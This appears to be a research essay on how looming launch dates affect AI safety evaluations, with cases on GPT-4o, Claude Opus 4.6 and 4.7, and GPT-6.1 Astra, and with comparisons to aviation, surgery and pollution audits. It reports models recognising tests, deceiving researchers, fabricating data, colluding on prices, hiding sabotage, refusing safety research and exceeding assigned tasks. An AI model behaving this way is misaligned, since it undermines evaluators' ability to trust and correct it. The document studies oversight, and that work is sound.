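If a developer kept its old snapshots and test logs, it could later check whether its evaluators had been short of time or had used a laxer standard. Some months after a launch, it would give one team the snapshot and plenty of time, but only the tools that existed when the company made its decision. It would give another team only the original logs, without telling them the launch date or what the company had concluded. If the first team found abilities that the original evaluators had missed, the evaluators had probably been short of time. If the second team found the logs more alarming than the original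 evaluators had, the evaluators had probably used a laxer standard. The second team would need to avoid hindsight, which might be difficult if the model had since become famous for causing trouble.

An experiment would give a more direct answer. Researchers could show evaluators the logs from the hacking example, tell half of them that the launch was in four days and the other half that it was in three months, and count how many successes and failures each group reclassified and how many evaluators recommended a delay. If 50 per cent of evaluators given the distant date would recommend a delay, and 30 per cent of those given the near one, the researchers would need about 93 evaluators in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 20 in each group, the chance would be about one in four.

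## Judging signs of misalignment in the last weeks before release

A close launch date can probably affect judgments about misalignment more than judgments about capabilities. A hacking test produces a count of successes, even if evaluators disagree about which ones to include, while an alignment assessment may produce only one strange transcript. Someone then has to decide whether the model has a dangerous tendency or did something odd once, and running the same test again may not settle it.

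### Odd episodes and innocent explanations

Andon Labs tests how well AI models can make money running a simulated vending-machine business. The test did not measure honesty, but Andon Labs saw Claude Opus 4.6 collude with competitors on prices and lie to suppliers about exclusivity. The model also promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then wavered in its written reasoning over whether to pay, because "every dollar counts".

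Anthropic gave a possible innocent explanation in its system card. The test's instructions told the model that only its final bank balance mattered and that it should do what it took to maximise profits. Anthropic wasn't certain how much these instructions had contributed, and warned developers to be careful with similar wording. The explanation is plausible, and an evaluator could test it by rerunning the simulation with milder instructions. But most odd episodes have a plausible explanation, and an evaluator in a hurry may accept it without testing it.

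Even frequent behaviour can be hard to interpret. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused to help with 60 per cent of safety research tasks. A model might refuse to help people study oversight in order to escape it, or because it has ethical objections to the research. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave ethical objections as its reason.

Developers also have fewer numerical thresholds for misalignment. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's tests for deception and hallucination as mainly for tracking progress, not blocking a launch. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had become better at hiding sabotage and sometimes took risky actions without permission. It concluded that "none rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment", but its summary doesn't specify what level would have.

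Without a fixed threshold, evaluators tend to compare a model with its predecessor. In a small pilot, an automated auditor got Opus 4.6 to fill a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Anthropic ran the same pilot on Opus 4.5, got similar results and noted that the weakness was not new. This comparison helps show whether the new model is more dangerous than the old one, but not whether the old one was safe enough. NASA reasoned in much the same way when it called familiar foam damage to the shuttle "in-family".

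### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in tests. UK AISI measured this ability in three Claude models before the release of Opus 4.6.

| UK AISI's measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| When asked, identifies which of two conversations is a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
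| When asked, recognises a single test conversation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested much less often than the older models did, but it was better at recognising tests. Someone who saw only how often it mentioned being tested could conclude that the problem was going away. Anthropic and UK AISI both found that the model was good at spotting tests and did not always say so.

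Test procedures can hide the problem further. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes simulated research work at Anthropic in which another AI model acts as the evaluator. The evaluator can rewind the conversation if the model under test voices strong suspicion, so the final transcript shows less suspicion than the whole session did.

A clean test result is weaker evidence of alignment when the model can recognise tests. Suppose a misaligned model would misbehave in 5 per cent of the test conversations that it believes are real, and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of them, the chance that 100 conversations would all look clean is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. The chance rises to about 6 per cent if it recognises 45.5 per cent of them, as Opus 4.6 did when asked, and to 61 per cent if it recognises 90 per cent. In that last case, the evaluators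 would need about 1,000 conversations to learn as much as from 100 unrecognised ones.

The calculation assumes that the model recognises tests at random. But it may recognise some scenarios every time, in which case repeating them would add nothing. Evaluators would need new, more realistic scenarios, which take far longer to produce than another thousand runs of the old ones. UK AISI also warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident it would not be caught. It found no sabotage by Opus 4.6 in three working days.

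### What a close launch date should do

If the research on auditors, pilots and software teams carries over to AI safety evaluators, they will more often describe odd model behavior as a harmless quirk when a launch is near. People in a hurry tend to keep their first explanation, and the first explanation of a strange transcript is usually innocent.

As a launch approaches, evaluators will also put off more of the follow-up work until after the release. They can do this without dismissing the finding, because "we will investigate further" sounds responsible whether or not the model ships in the meantime. They will describe open questions more mildly in their reports too, because someone who can't show that a behaviour is dangerous will hesitate to use words that could stop a launch.

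All of this also happens when nobody is in a hurry. Most oddities probably are quirks, some questions take months to answer, and careful researchers avoid alarming language. A case therefore supports these predictions only if some evidence suggests that people would have judged or acted differently with more time.

### The GPT-4o update that felt "slightly off"

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, then the product's main model. The update was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

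Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called a "vibe check", and some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and some of its researchers were working on related problems, but the release process did not include a test for it.

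The testers' concern reached the people deciding on the launch, so this was not a case of the mum effect. OpenAI says it had to choose whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It went ahead because of positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April the model was clearly misbehaving, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

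Users' approval was weak evidence against sycophancy, because people often enjoy being agreed with. Suppose the testers' unease had led OpenAI to put the chance of serious sycophancy at 20 per cent. If users would favour a sycophantic update 80 per cent of the time and a sound one 60 per cent of the time, a favourable A/B test should have *raised* that chance to 25 per cent (0.16/0.64). OpenAI had also trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes contributed to the problem. Its tests therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had been trained to win.

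OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and added sycophancy tests. It promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

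The case is good evidence that people can trust numbers over a vague but correct impression, but weaker evidence about the effect of launch dates. OpenAI's account mentions no deadline, and the company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. With another month, a team might have worked out what felt wrong, or it might have just collected more positive feedback from users.

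### The assessment that Apollo did not give

Apollo Research received an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it thought it was being tested.

Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It gave no formal assessment. Anthropic published a statement, which Apollo helped write, explaining that the tests should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

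Apollo observed a high rate of suspicion, which seems to conflict with UK AISI's 2.3 per cent. The teams used different scenarios and perhaps different snapshots, so both results may be right. But an evaluator could have quoted whichever result suited them, UK AISI's to reassure themselves or Apollo's to raise an alarm.

Apollo declined to give an assessment, which is the opposite of what the predictions suggest. It could have reported that it had found no egregious misalignment and let readers mistake that for evidence of safety.

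The missing assessment didn't stop the launch. Anthropic had other evidence, including tests by UK AISI and experiments of its own, in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and watched how its behaviour changed. But the release evidently didn't depend on a conclusive answer from Apollo, so an inconclusive test had the same effect on the schedule as a pass would have had.

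In its statement, Apollo mentioned the time its experiments would need but not the launch date. However, it is hard to see how the experiments could have been done in the ten days between the second snapshot and the release. This is the clearest public example of a schedule that left no time for follow-up work.

Anthropic published more of the argument for Opus 4.6's safety on 10 February, five days after the launch, in its *Sabotage Risk Report*. According to its contents list, the report rests partly on the claim that the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment, and it discusses the model's awareness of tests under that heading.

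### An AI reviewer for Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. The most awkward alignment finding about the model again concerned tests. When researchers suppressed patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to recognising an evaluation, the model became somewhat more deceptive, and the increase was slightly larger than in previous models. In some transcripts it fabricated data or claimed to be human. In one kind of failure, it looked for flaws in software, found none and inserted fake ones.

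*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, a blog post that quotes the system card at length, reports that Anthropic called these results "moderately concerning" because some of the model's apparent honesty might depend on its belief that it was being tested. The executive summary's sentence on the finding describes the effect as "modest overall" and doesn't call it concerning. There is an innocent explanation here too, since interfering with a model's internal activity might disturb its behaviour in ways unrelated to tests.

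Before publishing the system card, Anthropic gave a near-final draft of its alignment section to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had decided not to release generally. Mythos Preview could also read relevant internal staff discussions. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented those discussions or left out important concerns, and printed the reply in section 6.1.3.

*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* quotes the reply, which called the draft a fair summary that disclosed the main concerns. But the reply described some of the opening bullet points as "milder" than the detailed sections, or than the words researchers had used during the work. It also noted that Anthropic had assembled the assessment "under real time pressure", with less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. The researchers themselves had identified questions they would have liked more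 time to resolve, especially about the model's awareness of tests. Anthropic broadly agreed with this description of the limitations.

These remarks closely match two of the predictions. The researchers would have done more follow-up work with more time, and the most prominent text was milder than the discussion behind it. The reply doesn't show that the pressure changed the decision to release the model. Researchers may also use stronger words early on because they know less, and according to the reply, the detailed sections were consistent with where the internal discussions ended.

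The reply wasn't an independent judgment of whether Opus 4.7 was safe, either. Mowshowitz points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Anthropic asked whether the draft matched its internal discussions, not whether those discussions had reached the right conclusion. If everyone had overlooked a danger, an accurate summary would have omitted it too. Both models also came from the same company.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, defended the method in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Outsiders can't read the company's internal messages, and they have reason to doubt employees under pressure to reach a favourable answer. They can more easily trust that Anthropic didn't lie about what a model wrote. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suggested giving the reviewer deliberately misleading drafts to see whether its answer changed. Until somebody does this, a favourable review is hard to interpret,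 because the reviewer might approve of almost anything. The reviewer's criticisms are more convincing, because Anthropic had little reason to want them and agreed with them anyway.

When it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as very low, though higher than before Mythos Preview. By September 2026, it had raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The change came with newer models, so it doesn't show that the verdict on Opus 4.7 was wrong.

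Anthropic didn't always prefer the reassuring evidence. In its tests, the next model in the series, Opus 4.8, mentioned being evaluated more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview. A separate automated audit suggested the opposite. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic seemed confident that the audit's more reassuring result was wrong.

### The launch that OpenAI called off

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that, according to Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. The planned launch was then 3 to 33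 days away, depending on its date in October.

During OpenAI's internal testing, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The model was meant to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which would have made these faults more serious. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a separate New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards.

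So a late finding of misalignment can stop a launch. This case differs from the other three in several ways, any of which might explain the outcome.

The evidence seems to have been stronger in this case. The reports describe several kinds of misbehaviour in internal testing, whereas the GPT-4o testers had an impression they couldn't name and Apollo had no result it was willing to interpret. It is harder to call a model quirky when it deceives its testers and also ignores the limits of its tasks.

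OpenAI also had a standard that the model could fail to meet. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training for two weeks and says it used the time partly to strengthen its alignment training and thresholds. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Under such rules, an evaluator who reports a failure doesn't have to argue from scratch that misalignment is a reason to delay. OpenAI had promised to treat it as one about 17 months earlier, after the GPT-4o update, although nothing public shows that this promise made the difference.

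The timing may also have made people more alert. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During this pause, it announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. On the same day it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a large training run before continuing it. Two recent incidents may have made OpenAI's staff stricter, much like the food inspectors after a bad visit.

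Finally, OpenAI may have lost little by cancelling the launch. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, so customers already had new models. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026). If the shelved model would have been the company's best for only a few weeks, OpenAI lost much less by cancelling it than it would have by cancelling its only major release of the year. Frequent releases leave evaluators less time for each model, but they may also make it easier for a company to cancel one.

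One case isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether OpenAI was right, because nobody will learn what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done had it been released. OpenAI said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, which suggests it was still willing to accept some delay.

### How these cases became public

Outsiders know about all four cases partly because developers chose to disclose information about them. Anthropic could have left out Apollo's statement or the AI reviewer's remarks, and few people would have noticed. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o decision after the model's behaviour had become obvious to users. If the update had been much less sycophantic, the testers' unease might never have become public.

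A developer that publishes its doubts will therefore provide more examples of hurried judgment than one that keeps them private, even if the developer that publishes is more careful. Two of the four cases involve Anthropic, but they can't show that it rushes more than its competitors.

The record also omits some cautious decisions. A company that finds a problem three weeks before an unannounced launch can move the date, fix the model and mention only the fix in the system card. For example, the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested became public through court testimony.

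## Procedures that make objections easier to raise and harder to ignore

Some of OpenAI's testers said that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, and the company launched it anyway. Those testers had already spoken up, so training them to do so would not have helped. Airlines and hospitals have mostly tried to help people voice concerns, but some regulators, and NASA, have also changed who pays the people who raise them and who has to listen. Changing how inspectors are hired and paid has stronger experimental support than training does, although the best experiment took place in Indian factories.

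### Training people to speak up

In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The jet ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but they either didn't grasp the danger or didn't convey it to the captain. NASA held a workshop on such accidents the next year, and airlines began to develop what is now called crew resource management. Crews learn to brief each other, ask questions and state a concern more firmly if the captain ignores it. They practise in a simulator and then discuss what they did.

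Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. Crews generally liked it, and many worked together better in simulators afterwards, but the studies couldn't show that it prevented accidents, which are too rare for a simple test. If an airline had one accident per million flights and training halved the rate, researchers would need about 47 million flights with the training and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

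Under aviation's two-challenge rule, a pilot who challenges a colleague twice without getting an adequate answer takes the controls. Medicine borrowed the rule, and in a hospital someone who has raised a concern twice goes to another senior person or takes other action to protect the patient.

In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (2009), May Pian-Smith and colleagues had 40 trainee anaesthetists work through a simulated case in which senior colleagues made questionable decisions. In the discussion afterwards, the trainees learned the two-challenge rule and a way to phrase a challenge by saying what they had seen and what worried them, then asking how the other person saw it. In a second simulated case, they challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively. An AI safety evaluator might use the same phrasing: "Six of these failures were close to succeeding when time ran out,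 so I don't think this score rules anything out. What makes you comfortable with it?"

There was no control group. By the second case, the trainees knew what the exercise was about and had just had some practice, so they might have improved without the rule.

Daniel Raemer and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 71 qualified anaesthetists, published in 2016 as *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*. Thirty-five attended a workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, and the other 36 did the simulation first. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they spoke up.

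The groups were so small that the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Trainees may also be easier to influence than doctors with settled habits. But the trial is the better test, and it gives little reason to expect much from a single workshop.

Uncertainty about whether there was a problem at all was one of the obstacles the anaesthetists mentioned most, and getting a second opinion was one of the things that helped. An evaluator with an ambiguous result may therefore benefit more from a colleague who has time to read the logs than from assertiveness training.

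The rule also depends on what a person can do after the second challenge. A first officer can take over the aircraft, but an evaluator who has told the head of safety twice about a doubtful score has no comparable option unless the company names someone else who must hear the concern and can stop the launch.

### Checklists

Someone following the two-challenge rule still has to choose when to speak, and the NTSB's review of airline accidents suggested that people often wait because there is no obvious moment to do so. A checklist can create that moment. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist has three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. At the second, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each state their concerns about the patient.

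*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Alex Haynes and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent. In the four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance.

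Ontario then introduced checklists across the province. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths ran from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds to a 3 per cent increase, which is compatible with a useful benefit but not with a reduction close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

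One explanation is that the eight hospitals would have improved anyway, since their study had no control group either. Another is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Hospitals there reported very high compliance, but a completed form doesn't prove that anyone listened. A randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, by Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015), favours the checklist. Departments introduced it in a random order, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent, but overall deaths did not fall significantly.

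An AI developer could add a pause to its launch process in which each evaluator in turn describes the result that worries them most. A checkbox marked "all concerns resolved" might be worse than nothing, because an evaluator who ticked it and later raised a concern would have to explain why they had changed their mind, much as shuttle contractors did once they had certified that their parts were ready.

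### Premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The leader asks a team that knows the plan well to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete. The leader uses the list to improve the plan.

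This should help with two problems from earlier sections. Many employees believe they shouldn't raise a problem without solid data, but nobody needs data to explain an imaginary failure. A junior evaluator can also say "we left the answers on the test machine" without accusing anyone.

The experimental evidence for the premortem is weaker than its reputation suggests. Klein's article cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that people are 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for an event when they imagine it has already happened, but the experiments didn't measure whether the reasons were correct. People gave more reasons for an outcome when they were told it was certain, and it made little difference whether the outcome was in the past or the future.

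Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 people assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways, such as listing pros and cons. This is promising if teams near a launch are overconfident, as Arkes and Blumer's students were about their nearly finished plane. But the experiment doesn't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate, and the participants had no launch to delay. There seems to be no good field experiment on whether premortems change real decisions.

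### Who chooses and pays the inspector

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose the work. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

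About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories, and in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of their readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to recruiting more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected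 the regulator to find out about it.

The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. Random assignment and central payment might achieve little without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to check than an AI model's intentions. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about a transcript. The Gujarat auditors were mostly misreporting what they had measured, whereas an evaluator near a launch is more likely to convince themselves that an alarming result is a bug.

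Even so, a regulator or an industry fund could copy the design fairly directly. It would need enough qualified evaluators to assign them at random, and a second team to repeat a sample of their tests.

A company can also get a fresh view by changing the people in charge. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. After senior managers left, banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off, as one would expect if people are reluctant to admit that a loan they approved has failed.

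But new managers have their own reason to be pessimistic, because they can blame this year's losses on their predecessors and take credit for the recovery. The study therefore shows that new people judge old commitments more harshly, but it doesn't show that their judgments are more accurate. An AI developer that brought in new evaluators for the release candidate might get more false alarms along with the true ones.

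### NASA's separate route for dissent

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to have engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule who could refuse to waive technical requirements. It recommended that headquarters fund them directly, so that a shuttle manager couldn't cut their budget. NASA reorganised its first version of this technical authority within a few years. Programme managers now manage cost and schedule, while technical authorities for engineering, safety and health report by a separate route. Anyone who disagrees with an important decision can ask for a formal dissent. Both sides write down the facts and their positions, and the dispute goes up both routes, if necessary as far as NASA's administrator.

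The first prominent test came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because foam might still come off some parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal because they saw the risk as one to the vehicle, not to the crew, who could have sheltered on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Griffin argued that a delay would create more schedule pressure later, since NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010.

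The flight succeeded, but that is weak evidence of who was right. The procedure ensured that, unlike before Challenger, the person making the decision knew exactly who objected and why, and explained in public why he was going ahead. The schedule still counted in favour of flying.

In 2024, NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should come home from the space station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, whose thrusters had malfunctioned. Boeing was confident that the capsule was safe, but NASA wasn't and brought it back empty. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, said that the Challenger and Columbia accidents had influenced the decision. The capsule landed safely, so the caution may have been unnecessary, though nobody could have known that beforehand. In its investigation, published in February 2026, NASA blamed the flight's problems on leadership and culture as well as hardware. It also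 found that arguments over how to bring the crew home had sometimes become unprofessional, so disagreement was evidently still uncomfortable despite a formal route for dissent.

### A review that began after the launch

AI developers have started to give outsiders a larger role, and the terms have changed quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic asked the evaluator METR to criticise its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on 11 February, six days after the model's release. It asked about more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February.

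METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment, because the model might have recognised the tests as artificial. It also doubted that a survey of 16 employees would reliably catch dangerous new capabilities. METR thought "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result, since Anthropic's follow-up may have pressured the five people who changed their answers.

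Anthropic revised its report in response to some of these criticisms, and METR then dropped six minor objections and two it had classed as significant. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried about undiscovered problems in the other experiments.

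METR's review came too late to affect the launch. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release the model, so an equally careful review before the release should have been less reassuring.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto hard to hide. In the end, METR only reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

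### Evaluators inside the companies

By the autumn of 2026, evaluators were working on the developers' premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had "employee-like access" to the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that there were six of them and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside OpenAI: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI models) and Goodfire (which studies their inner workings). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail.

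| Arrangement | Who pays | What the company can keep out of print | Who can delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report | The review mentions no payment | Anything, including the whole review | Anthropic, but the model was already out |
| METR inside Anthropic | METR takes no money but uses free computing | Non-public information | Anthropic |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Transluce takes no money, and OpenAI covers computing | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | OpenAI, including its board's safety committee |

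Anthropic made a real concession in giving up its veto, but its power to redact can still leave readers with conclusions they can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the rate at about twice the historical one, after about eleven weeks' work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and did so.

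In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator inside the company might find this kind of objection hard to make. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after 15 July.

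An evaluator's independence depends on more than who pays it. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding, which is close to the Gujarat design, would be better. METR avoids that problem by taking no payment, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to be inside the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Research on the mum effect suggests that such ties could matter even without payment.

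Gyges is right about authority. METR's willingness to question whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold is some evidence of its independence, although nobody can tell what METR might have said if it had no relationship with Anthropic to protect.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says the access it got is not comparable. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

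Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who doubts a test result, and who may already be reluctant to tell a manager, would therefore have to let the company know before discussing it with Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that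 researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but near a launch it could mean that the public learns of a problem only after the model is out.

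OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's in one respect. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a worried executive can't soften them first. Transluce can also take disputes over its access directly to the committee, which has asked for models to be delayed in the past. However, Transluce's pilot examines the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and doesn't review a particular launch.

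Evaluators who work away from a launch have weeks instead of days, and their findings don't threaten a particular release date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed month, regardless of the companies' release plans. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the most important barrier, because a clever misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. But a company still has to decide whether to release each model, and an evaluator who reports every few months may have no findings about the model under consideration. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the whole effort "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

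### Legal protection for employees

An evaluator whom the company ignores can go to the authorities. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects frontier AI developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most in-house evaluators. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. A developer can't prevent such a report by contract or punish the person who makes it.

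If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them even without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. Managers will find it harder to ignore a concern before a launch if the directors are going to hear about it.

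The employer still pays the evaluator's salary, and the law gives neither the evaluator nor the attorney general the power to delay a release during an investigation. The evaluator also needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. In the earlier example, where a delay was worthwhile above a 5 per cent chance of danger, an evaluator who put the chance at 8 per cent should recommend a delay, but might wonder whether a court would call that reasonable cause. They would have a stronger case if the company had broken a published promise about when it would release a model, because SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

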